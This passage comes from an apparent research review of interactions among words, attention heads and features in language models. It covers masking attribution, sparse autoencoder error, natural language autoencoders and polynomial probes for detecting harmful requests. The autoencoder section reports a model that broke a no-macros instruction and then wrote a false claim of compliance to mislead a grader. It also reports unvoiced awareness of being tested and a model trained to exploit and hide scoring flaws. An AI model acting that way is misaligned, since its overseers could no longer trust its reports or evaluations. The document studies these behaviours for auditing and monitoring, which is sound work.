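Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with LASSO, a linear regression that sets the weights of unimportant words to zero. They used long inputs from the same three tasks, plus image captions scored by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. (For the two question-answering tasks, their main text and appendix name different Llama models.) ProxySPEX was about 15–25% more faithful. It kept improving as the number of masks grew, while LASSO stopped, which suggests that LASSO was limited by adding up separate effects and not just by a lack of data. About 200 terms were enough for the reviews and captions, although a 256-word review has 32,640 word pairs alone. The 15–25% is one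 search method's gain on long inputs, not the total share due to interactions, which is above 60% for short HotpotQA inputs.

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, caution that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets and that interactions among words are hard to interpret. Bin Yu is also a co-author of both SPEX and ProxySPEX. SPEX recovered the sentences that people had marked as necessary for HotpotQA answers, but Sanchez and Yu point out that these annotations are flat sets of text, so they can't confirm how the parts combine.

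### Interactions among attention heads

The same design works for parts of the model. Each attention layer contains many heads that work in parallel, and an experimenter can set the output of any head to zero. In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe doing this in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They took three layers at a time, zeroed random subsets of the 96 heads 5,000 times, and recorded accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. In layers 1–3, the heads' effects mostly added up. Interactions accounted for more of the variance in layers 14–16 and 30–32, and most of them were between heads in the same layer.

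Part of this within-layer interaction may come from the procedure. After silencing some heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining ones in that layer to compensate, so each head's contribution depended on how many others were left. They scaled the early layers in the same way, however, so the scaling can't easily explain why interactions grow with depth. The interactions were also useful for pruning. When Butler and colleagues used each fit to choose which heads to remove, the models pruned with ProxySPEX scored higher on 111 new questions than those pruned with LASSO.

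*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the effects of removing heads add, and treats interactions as noise. Its method still finds important heads well. Removing the five heads it selected in Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by 41 points and accuracy on general benchmarks by one point. In a direct comparison, removing the heads this method found with 300 runs did almost the same damage as removing those ProxySPEX found with 500. ProxySPEX had only a tenth of its original budget, but it also had an easier search, through 96 heads instead of 1,024.

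Predicting what happens when several heads are missing is harder than finding the important ones. Bair and colleagues' baselines are evidence that the effects of removing heads don't add. One baseline ranks all heads by how much damage removing each one alone does, then removes the top five. Another ranks the remaining heads again after each removal. If the effects were additive, both would pick the same heads, apart from noise. Ranking again did more damage to all four skills they tested. The ability to swear, for example, dropped by 88 points instead of 60. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because removing a backup head does little damage until the head it backs up is gone.

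### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, used information theory to measure synergy between attention heads. At each of 100 generated tokens, they recorded the length of each head's output vector as a measure of how strongly the head responded. For every pair of heads, they then estimated how much information about the pair's next values was available only from both heads together (synergy) and how much was available from either head alone (redundancy). Heads in the middle layers ranked as mostly synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as mostly redundant. The pattern appeared in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and in a DeepSeek model where they compared expert modules instead of heads. In Pythia-1B, which has public training snapshots, the pattern was absent at first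 and developed gradually during training.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then removed units in order of synergy, which changed the models' next-token probabilities more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads also lowered scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, more than adding it to random or redundant heads. In a 1.5-billion-parameter math model, reinforcement learning gave better results when it updated only the more synergistic half of the heads than when it updated only the redundant half or a random half. Supervised fine-tuning showed no such difference.

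These results show that the ranking picks out heads that matter, but they don't show that the heads' effects aren't additive, because even a plain sum has high synergy. The comparison with random heads also leaves open whether synergy or position explains the difference. Synergistic heads sit in the middle layers and random ones are spread over the whole model, so the middle layers might simply matter more for these tasks. But early heads are not always redundant and safe to damage. Bair and colleagues found single heads near the start of several models whose removal ruined most skills. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one such head lowered the math score by 81 points.

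The late layers look interactive in the ProxySPEX study and redundant here, but these findings conflict less than they seem to because redundancy is a form of interaction. When two heads can replace each other, removing both does more damage than the separate removals added together.

### Why transformers may favor low-order functions

Butler and colleagues cite theoretical work that gives a reason to expect interactions in small groups. It concerns sensitivity, which for a yes-or-no output is the number of words whose individual masking or unmasking would change the answer, averaged over all masked versions. With the answers coded as +1 and −1, the squared Fourier coefficients add up to one, and

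average sensitivity = Σ |S| c(S)², summed over all groups of words S,

where |S| is the number of words in the group and c(S) its coefficient. Average sensitivity is therefore the average order of the terms, weighted by their share of the total. An XOR of n words has sensitivity n, the maximum, because changing any word always changes the answer.

Hahn and Rofin proved in 2024 that transformers computing very sensitive functions of long inputs occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights. A small change to the weights spoils the function, so training is unlikely to find such weights or stay at them. Abbe and colleagues studied networks whose training data leave out some combinations of inputs, and found that these networks tend to learn the lowest-order function that fits the rest. By this reasoning, a model that had seen many questions about bleach and many about ammonia, but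 none about both, would tend to add their effects and could miss the danger of mixing them.

Neither result implies that outputs are additive. A function with interactions among pairs and triples of inputs is also low-order, as the HotpotQA figures illustrate. The bias toward low-order functions makes it less likely that refusal depends on a combination of 20 words, but it gives little evidence about whether refusal depends on combinations of two or three.

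### AND-OR interactions

Another line of research, associated with Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, starts from the Möbius form. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) reports that a few of the form's terms approximate the outputs of well-trained networks on many tasks. These terms are AND interactions, which contribute only when all their words are present. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) adds OR interactions, which contribute when at least one word is present. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) reports that most interactions in the networks it examines are close to zero and only about 20 to 80 are strong. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) aims to prove that such sparsity usually emerges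 in trained networks. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses interactions between words to study why supervised fine-tuning works well for small networks but can have inconsistent or harmful effects on large language models.

Some of the sparsity comes from the method. AND terms alone can reproduce all the outputs exactly. Adding OR terms roughly doubles the number of terms, which makes many exact decompositions possible, and the 2023 note on AND-OR interactions includes a step that makes the chosen decomposition sparser. A short list of strong terms shows that a concise description exists, but not that the network computes its answer that way. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* acknowledges that no theory guaranteed that a strong interaction was a meaningful concept.

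Kang and colleagues object that AND interactions amplify small variations in the output. The term for a group of ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs. If each output has an independent error of typical size e, the term has an error of about 32e. A Fourier term for a ten-word prompt averages the same 1,024 outputs, so its error is about e/32. Kang and colleagues say this kind of noise made the search algorithm in *Learning to Understand*, a paper some of them had written a year earlier, fail in practice.

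Despite the exact match, the interactions account for the model's logic only among the words selected for masking, not among all the words in the input, according to *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024).

### Whether masked prompts are too unnatural

Random masks hide about half of a prompt's words, so faithfulness hardly reflects how a model behaves near the original prompt. Models rarely see text with so many gaps during training. An interaction between two words might mean that the model combines their meanings, or only that it can't parse the sentence without both.

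The best available check is to replace words with synonyms, which keeps the prompt readable. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered correctly only 8% of the time. Shapley values attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a strong interaction among those two words, "pulling" and "lever". Butler and colleagues report that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" changed little, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero.

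So an interaction found with masks correctly predicted the effect of a natural change in wording, at least for this prompt. It's weaker evidence that the effect can't be broken down into separate effects of individual words, because replacing four words is a bigger change than replacing one or two, and a score that adds the words' effects and then applies a cutoff could produce the same pattern. The result also may not hold for other models. Llama-3.2-3B failed the same puzzle about as often, but SPEX found different interactions in it.

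### What carries over to refusal and deception

The masking studies cover sentiment, question answering, captions and one puzzle. None of the six task categories in the synergy study concerns safety. Bair and colleagues removed heads while testing hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but these tests don't measure whether a model refuses to share that knowledge. A search for a masking study of refusal prompts found none. Prakash and colleagues come closest with a model of pairwise interactions in refusal, but the interactions are between features inside the network rather than words in the prompt. None of the work described here measures deception.

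The additive share was 84% for short movie reviews and 38% for short HotpotQA inputs. Refusal could resemble either, so these figures can't replace a direct measurement. If one alarming word is usually enough to trigger refusal, adding up the effects of individual words would predict it well. If refusal also depends on the word's context, as it must for the model to treat "kill a Python process" differently from "kill a person", interactions between pairs of words should matter more.

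Short requests would need few runs. "How do I kill a Python process?" has seven words, so running the model on all 128 combinations of kept and replaced words would give the exact effect of every word and every interaction, without SPEX or any assumption of sparsity. Replacing words with harmless alternatives instead of blanks would keep the requests readable. Measuring the log-odds of refusal, rather than just whether the model refuses, would avoid mistaking the effect of a refusal threshold for an interaction between words.

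## How much of an activation a sparse dictionary reproduces

Masking experiments treat the words of a prompt as its features. Experiments inside a model usually use the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE reproduces only part of each activation, so an account that adds up latents leaves out whatever the SAE doesn't reproduce. A poor reconstruction could mean that the latents miss some features or combinations of features. Even a perfect one wouldn't prove that refusal is additive, because later layers can still multiply the features they read.

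### Two scores that can disagree

Variance explained compares the SAE's error with that of a trivial guess:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared size of x − x̂) / (average squared distance of x from its mean).

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean activation, and a score of 1 is an exact copy.

The other score measures how much the model's loss rises when researchers replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the remaining layers run. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. Researchers often convert the rise to loss recovered, which is 100% if the loss doesn't rise and 0% if it rises as much as it does when the activation is deleted. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, trained ordinary SAEs on four models of up to two billion parameters, with 64 of 16,384 latents active on each token.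 These SAEs recovered 97% to 99% of the loss.

Deleting an activation raises the loss so much that the percentage of loss recovered makes an SAE look better than it is. For example, if deletion raises a model's loss from 2.5 to 10, an SAE that recovers 98% of that increase leaves the loss at 2.65, which makes perplexity 16% higher than the original model's.

The two scores can disagree because variance explained weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, whether or not the model uses it. For example, an activation might consist of two numbers, one with a variance of 99 that later layers don't use and one with a variance of 1 that determines whether the model refuses. An SAE that reproduced the first number and dropped the second would explain 99% of the variance but remove the model's ability to refuse.

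Real models come uncomfortably close to this. At a few token positions, often the first, some numbers in the residual stream become enormous. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the middle layers of ten models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, largely because of these outliers. An SAE reproduces that direction almost perfectly, so nearly all its error lies elsewhere. If w is the direction's share of the variance, then

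unexplained share in all other directions ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, about 99.9% of the activation variance lies in the dominant directions. Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoders (SAEs) explained 99.96% of the model's total variance but left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained. Across the models they tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%.

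They also checked published dictionaries, including the SAEs that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues trained on Google's Gemma 3 models for *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). These SAEs have up to about a million latents each. A ratio near 1 in the table means the usual score is a fair guide to the other directions.

| Published SAEs | Unexplained share in the other directions ÷ total unexplained share (median) |
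|---|---|
| Qwen-Scope, all activations | 98.8 |
| Qwen-Scope, without the most extreme 0.8% of activations | about 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Pythia | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.02–1.05 |

The dominant direction also distorts rankings of latents by how much damage removing each one does. An SAE can build that direction out of several latents that each point partly elsewhere, as long as the stray parts cancel. Removing one latent leaves the stray parts of the others uncancelled, and this accounted for 88% to 100% of the damage in the four models where Delisle and Tan measured it. When they retrained the GPT-2 SAE from a different random start, an average of 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no counterpart. A large effect from removing one latent can therefore be an accident of how the SAE divided up the activation.

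Sparsity also affects the two scores differently. He et al. found that letting their Qwen3 SAEs use more latents per token barely changed the variance explained but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. One remedy is to train for both scores, as McDougall et al. did when they fine-tuned some of their SAEs with a penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities as well as on squared error.

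### The dark-matter study

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the unexplained part itself. They ran published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. On 150,000 of these they fitted a linear map that predicts the SAE's error from the original activation, and they tested the map on the rest. It divides the error into two parts:

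x − x̂ = linear error (what the map predicts) + nonlinear error (what remains).

If an SAE lacks a latent for a feature, its reconstruction error will contain that feature's direction multiplied by its strength. A linear map can usually predict the strength from the activation, so a missing feature should show up mainly as linear error.

The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. Shrinkage could explain some of this, since the Gemma reconstructions were about 10% too short, but not all of it. An error due only to shrinkage would point in the same direction as the activation, and the predicted errors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with it.

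Engels and colleagues then compared SAEs of different sizes for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, each with about 60 active latents per token. The nonlinear error stayed near 12% of the activation's variance at every size from 16,000 to a million latents. The total unexplained share of the variance followed the curve 0.186 + 2.708/W^0.317, where W is the number of latents. The next table applies this curve and divides the linear error into a part that shrinks as the dictionary grows and a part that doesn't.

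| Latents | Linear error that shrinks | Linear error that stays | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 12% | 6% | 12% | 31% |
| About 1 million | 3% | 6% | 12% | 22% |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 0% | 6% | 12% | 19% |

Making the dictionary 64 times larger removes less than a third of the error, and the share of the error that is nonlinear rises from about two fifths to more than half. The last row assumes that this trend continues. The nonlinear error stays at 12% only in the middle layers. At other layers it shrank somewhat in larger dictionaries.

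Engels and colleagues added the linear and nonlinear parts of the error back to the reconstruction, one at a time, before passing it to the next layer. Each part restored the model's predictive ability roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slight advantage for the linear part. Leaving out the nonlinear part therefore makes the model's predictions worse.

A new SAE trained only on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained only on the linear part. The latents from the nonlinear part were also about five percentage points less interpretable. Both gaps are in the direction expected if the nonlinear part contained fewer undiscovered features, but they are too small to show that it contains none.

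### What the error could consist of

Some of the error shrinks as dictionaries grow, and the obvious explanation is that smaller dictionaries miss features that larger ones find. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this with SAEs trained only on clinical text. These SAEs left a smaller error on clinical text than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs did, and a linear map could predict less of that error. A dictionary trained on one subject apparently has room for that subject's rarer features. Size helps less with the rest of the error, because large SAEs mostly do badly on the same tokens as small ones.

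The remaining linear error could come from dense features, which are active on most tokens. An SAE limited to 60 latents per token is poorly suited to representing features that are almost always active. The massive direction is an extreme example, and according to Delisle and Tan, a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues found pairs of dense Gemma Scope latents pointing in opposite directions along it. Delisle and Tan gave this direction a separate channel and trained the SAE on everything else. Error in the other directions fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 1% to 5% in the other models they tested. So one dense direction can take up a lot of an SAE's capacity, but removing it leaves most of the error in place. Some of that error may come from weaker dense directions, which a single channel wouldn't absorb.

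Features with several dimensions, such as the circles for days of the week, may explain the nonlinear part of an SAE's error. An SAE can reproduce a circle exactly with four latents (up, down, left and right), but usually two of them must be active at once. Sparsity favors spacing more latents around the circle and activating only one at a time. With seven latents and the data points both spread evenly around the circle, the SAE misses about 6% of the circle's variance, and a linear map can predict only about 6% of that error. Almost all of the error is therefore nonlinear, even though the circle lies in a flat plane and is simply added to other features.

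Retraining gives some indirect support for this reading. Delisle and Tan cite a 2026 finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that retraining an SAE often fails to reproduce individual latents but largely reproduces the subspaces that groups of latents span. We would expect this if many features were planes or larger subspaces with no preferred directions inside them. Some features may not fit in any small subspace. Engels and colleagues mention onion-like representations, found by Csordás and colleagues in small recurrent networks, that store information in a vector's length as well as its direction.

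An SAE can leave nonlinear error even when the activation is a plain sum of one-dimensional features. Suppose 100 features are present and the SAE can use only 60 latents. It drops the 40 weakest features, and which 40 are weakest depends on the strengths of all 100. The encoder's thresholds have a similar effect. To test how much of the error came from the encoder, Engels and colleagues replaced it with a search for the best latents, keeping the number of active latents the same. Total error fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. The nonlinear part was smaller in SAEs that could use more latents per token, so the limit on active latents probably causes some of it.

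The last possibility is that the features really interact, so that two together add something to the activation that neither adds alone. This would also produce nonlinear error, and the linear map can't distinguish it from circular features or dropped ones. A more direct test is to let the decoder multiply latents and see whether the error shrinks.

### Adding products to the decoder

Koromilas and colleagues built such a decoder. Their example is "Starbucks", whose meaning isn't the sum of "star" and "coffee". An ordinary SAE has to give the company a latent of its own or represent it as the two words appearing together. PolySAE keeps the ordinary encoder, which produces a list z of latent strengths, and reconstructs the activation as

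x̂ = b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z).

Here z ⊗ z is the list of all products of two strengths, and z ⊗ z ⊗ z is the list of all products of three. The columns of A, B and Γ are the directions that single latents, pairs and triples contribute. If the learned numbers λ₂ and λ₃ are zero, the formula describes an ordinary SAE.

With 16,384 latents there are 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate direction for each. PolySAE instead forms a small number of weighted sums of the latents, typically 64, and multiplies each sum by itself. If one of them is 0.6 × coffee + 0.8 × star, its square is

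0.36 coffee² + 0.64 star² + 0.96 coffee × star.

Only the last term is an interaction. The other two each depend on a single latent, so the "interaction" part of the decoder also contains additive effects. All pairs share the same 64 squares, which limits the tensor rank in the sense described earlier and adds only about 3% to the SAE's parameters for GPT-2.

PolySAE's product terms did not improve reconstruction. Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs in 12 combinations of model and training method. Its squared error was slightly higher in seven, equal in two and slightly lower in three, and the loss recovered never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points. If activations contained large pairwise products that no sum of latents could reproduce, the extra terms should have reduced the error. The test could still miss interactions, because a large dictionary can already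 contain latents for common combinations, and 64 shared squares may be too few to capture thousands of unrelated interactions.

Koromilas and colleagues trained probes to recognize things like the topic of a news article or the language of a text from the single most informative latent. Probes on PolySAE's latents scored about eight points higher on average than probes on an ordinary SAE's in F1, a measure of accuracy that penalizes both false alarms and misses. The probes read only the latents, not the products, so the gain shows that the latents became more specific, perhaps because the products absorbed some variation due to context. When the probes read five latents, the average advantage falls to between five and six points, and for one method on Gemma-2-2B the ordinary SAE leads by seven.

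Koromilas and colleagues tested whether the products merely reflect which features often appear together. They compared the strength of each pair's interaction in the decoder with how often its two latents were active on the same token, and found a correlation of only 0.06. Their baseline, the covariance of an ordinary SAE's latents, had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence. This baseline is weak because covariance itself measures how latents vary together, while interaction strength is a property of the decoder's weights. Random weights would also have a correlation near zero. The test rules out simple copying of co-occurrence but doesn't show that the products represent combined meanings.

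Reading the pairs gives better evidence. GPT-4o mini rated 70,000 of the strongest interactions on how well each matched the concept its two latents suggest together, and 12% scored above 0.9. Koromilas and colleagues also steered GPT-2 toward 27 combined concepts. For instance, adding PolySAE's "Canada" and "oil" directions led the model to name the Keystone XL pipeline. PolySAE's directions worked better than the ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. But the steering vector was the sum of the two single-latent directions, without the product term, so this result is evidence that PolySAE's latents are better and provides little evidence about interactions.

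### Describing an activation in text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) represent an activation as text instead of as a sum of dictionary features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which uses two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from those passages alone. The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for closer reconstructions. Both first train on summaries written by Claude, because some early runs without this step produced garbled text.

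A text description of an activation can express relations that a list of features loses, such as who bit whom. But it doesn't show how the activation stores those relations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that one can't tell which part of an activation led to a given phrase.

For three Claude models, the descriptions reproduced 60% to 80% of the variance at one layer. These figures aren't comparable with the 69% to 78% on the dark-matter curve for SAEs of up to a million latents on Gemma 2 9B. The models differ, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scaled every activation to the same length, which removes differences in length that an SAE has to reproduce.

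Anthropic used NLAs in audits before releasing models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The NLA descriptions showed a fixation on the user's supposed native language well before the reply began, which led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview broke an instruction not to use macros and added a line to its script claiming that it had used none. The NLA text described the line as a way to mislead a grader, a motive the model's output never mentioned. For Opus 4.6, the descriptions mentioned being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said that it suspected a test.

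Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLAs with SAEs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents with an NLA could identify the underlying cause without seeing the training data, but SAEs did not reliably help them. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the general idea of exploiting the scoring system. This may be because the SAE's training text never discussed such flaws, whereas the NLA began as a copy of a model that had learned about them. That explanation is simpler than concluding that the motive existed only as a combination of features.

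The descriptions also contain many false statements, such as quotations that don't appear in the prompt. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to check claims one by one. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem lies in the training goal, because a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. For example, the NLA's descriptions mentioned tests less often when researchers made prompts more realistic, but Šekrst and Geld argue that the same would happen if the activation recorded only that a prompt looked artificial.

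Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' best reply is an experiment in which they edited the description of an activation and used the resulting change to steer the model. Opus 4.6 had a hint in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the difference between the two reconstructed activations, which made odd answers much more common. Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the activation to the choice, but they point out that the activation could represent the instructions instead of a belief about them.

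Better reconstruction doesn't always make NLAs more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tracked them on several tests. All scores rose over the first 100 training steps. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing the method behind a math answer or the period in which a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help reconstruction more may replace details useful to an auditor. A short final training phase that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests.

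## Detecting harmful requests: what interaction terms add to a linear probe

A safety monitor only has to recover one label from an activation, such as whether a request is harmful, rather than reproduce the whole activation. To test whether interactions help with this, researchers can train two probes on the same activations and labels, one linear and one that can also multiply the activation's numbers together. The difference in the probes' performance on new prompts shows how much interactions help predict that label at that layer.

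The gain from adding interaction terms to a linear probe is a gain in classification performance, so it isn't comparable with the shares of variance from masking experiments. Most of the studies report F1 or AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### A probe built one degree at a time

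Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend the linear probe to what they call a truncated polynomial classifier. They average a prompt's residual-stream activations over all its tokens, which gives one list of numbers z, and compute

score = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + …

The constant and the first sum form an ordinary linear probe. The later sums add products of two to five entries of z. Because z is an average over tokens, these products can combine information from early in the prompt with information from later in it.

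In Gemma-3-27B, z has 5,376 entries, so the pair term alone would need 28.9 million weights. Oldfield and colleagues therefore use a low-rank form,

score = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ,

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. Each uₖᵣ is a learned direction, and uₖᵣ·z is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. Raising that sum to the power k produces all the products of degree k at once. As in PolySAE's decoder, the result also includes powers of single numbers, so a gain from the higher terms can reflect a curve along one direction instead of an interaction between two.

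Oldfield and colleagues first fit the linear probe and freeze it, then train the degree-two weights to improve on its predictions, freeze those, and continue to degree five. This produces five usable classifiers, the first of which is exactly the linear probe, so any difference between the first and the fifth comes from the added terms.

A monitor can also save computation by stopping after the linear term when the score is clear and computing further terms only for ambiguous prompts. In Gemma-3-27B, this often matched the full polynomial with only slightly more computation than the linear probe, so most prompts didn't require the interaction terms.

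### The gain on harmful prompts

Oldfield and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many adversarial ones. It has 86,800 training examples, a fifth of which they set aside for validation, and 1,700 test examples. The table gives F1 in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Linear, test | Fifth order, test | Linear, validation | Fifth order, validation |
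|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.86 | 97.83 | 98.34 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.57 | 95.77 | 97.62 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 | 97.37 | 98.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 84.48 | 95.10 | 97.18 |

On the test set, the polynomial probe scores between 0.04 and 1.35 points higher than the linear probe, which closes at most a tenth of the linear probe's gap to a perfect score. Differences this small come from a few dozen prompts at most. On the validation set, the polynomial probe closes between a quarter and almost half of the gap. The interaction terms therefore capture regularities in the training pool, but much of their benefit disappears on the separate test set. Both probes also score about ten points lower on the test set than on the validation set, a much larger difference than the choice of degree makes.

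The polynomial form probably doesn't limit the gain. Small neural networks with as many weights as the polynomial scored slightly lower on the test set for all four models. Training the polynomial up to degree ten brought little further improvement.

The choice of layer matters as much as the products do. For Llama-3.2-3B, the 83.24 in the table comes from layer 16. In a wider sweep, both probes had their best validation scores at layer 12, where the linear probe reached 84.62 and the polynomial reached 84.78. Someone choosing among all the layers in the sweep would have picked layer 12 and found a gap of 0.16 points.

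Gains on particular kinds of request can be larger than the average gain. At layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B, the polynomial was almost 10% more accurate than the linear probe on two categories, private information about individuals and social stereotypes. Context plausibly matters more in these categories, since the same personal detail can be harmless in one request and invasive in another. But these gains may be overstated, because Oldfield and colleagues singled out the two categories for their large gains and each contains only part of a small test set.

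Stronger evidence that interaction terms sometimes help comes from ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts of which about 7% are toxic. Without retraining, the linear probe scored an F1 of 46.27 and the polynomial probe 57.66. The polynomial caught slightly more of the toxic prompts (82% against 79%) and flagged fewer of the harmless ones (8% against 12.5%). A different cutoff alone can't explain an improvement in both. Oldfield and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to different standards of harm. For example, the polynomial flagged a request for bikini wallpapers that ToxicChat counts as harmless.

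*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) tests another kind of nonlinearity, in probes that detect high-stakes conversations such as requests for medical advice. One probe learns how much weight to give each token, so its score multiplies one function of a token's activation by another. In Llama-3.3-70B, it did only slightly better than a plain average over tokens.

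### Why the interactions are hard to read

A polynomial shows exactly how much each product adds to its score. In an example from Oldfield and colleagues, the polynomial cut off after degree two gave a request for nuclear bomb instructions a log-odds score of 18.11, a very confident "harmful" classification. Two of the most influential pairs of numbers in the activation contributed 0.005 each. Oldfield and colleagues say the combinations are dense and have no obvious meaning to a human reader, and they suggest building polynomials on SAE latents instead or forcing most of the products to zero.

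The product of just two directions can spread over millions of pairs of numbers, so rank is a better guide than density to how many separate interactions harmfulness depends on. Ranks from 32 to 256 gave similar results, while polynomials with a single direction per degree often failed to improve reliably on the linear probe. The polynomial therefore seems to need more than one direction per degree to be useful, but not hundreds.

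### Labels that require a product

Lee and Kondor, whose theorem identifies polynomials as the natural extension of linear probes, tested labels defined by interactions between features. A subject and a verb agree if both are singular or both are plural, which is the opposite of XOR. In three small Pythia models, they trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties such as number and tense. They applied each probe to both the subject and the verb, then trained a second classifier on the 60 resulting scores.

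| Model | Weighted sum of scores | With one product of two weighted sums | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.901 | 16.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.930 | 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.955 | 20.0 |

Allowing every pairwise product among the 60 scores gave an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.87, worse than allowing only one product, because the classifier nearly memorized its training data. Products of raw activations helped much less, adding 3 to 9 points. The gap between probes with and without product terms therefore depends on how well a probe can learn the interaction from limited data, and a small gap may mean only that the probe failed to find the interaction.

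The experiment also shows that a large gap is weak evidence about the model. To prevent shortcuts, Lee and Kondor took each subject and verb from different sentences, so the model never processed the two words together and can't have computed whether they agree. The interaction comes from how the label is defined, and the second classifier computes it by multiplying.

On a different task, third-order terms added at most 0.1 points. The label was a three-way AND, such as whether a word is a noun, plural and the object of its verb. A weighted sum with a cutoff can already classify any AND correctly, so third-order terms had little to add. In another test, where the label was whether an odd number of three statements were true, a linear classifier performed at chance, a second-order one scored at most 0.68, and a third-order one scored at least 0.999. Some labels therefore require third-order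 terms, and the small gain on ANDs doesn't show how common those labels are.

Lee and Kondor tested whether linear probes could detect a model's mistakes, which they defined as answering a harmful prompt or refusing a harmless one. They ran Qwen-2.5-7B on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, once with strict instructions and once with instructions to be helpful. One probe estimated risk from the prompt, another measured refusal from the response, and a classifier combined the two scores. A weighted sum of the scores reached an AUROC of 0.906, and adding their product raised it to 0.976.

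A weighted sum would have performed at chance on a balanced XOR. The sum probably did better here because one kind of mistake was more common than the other, so "risky minus refused" ranked most mistakes near the top. The test shows that a monitor for mistakes should multiply its two scores, but not that recognizing harm requires interaction terms, because the linear probe for risk had an AUROC of 0.999 by itself.

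### Probes on SAE latents

A linear probe might be able to detect harmful intent even if that intent depends on many features. Probes on SAE latents can test this because they can be restricted to a few latents. These probes still compute a weighted sum, so comparing them with a linear probe on raw activations tests whether a few features are enough, but not whether interactions between features matter.

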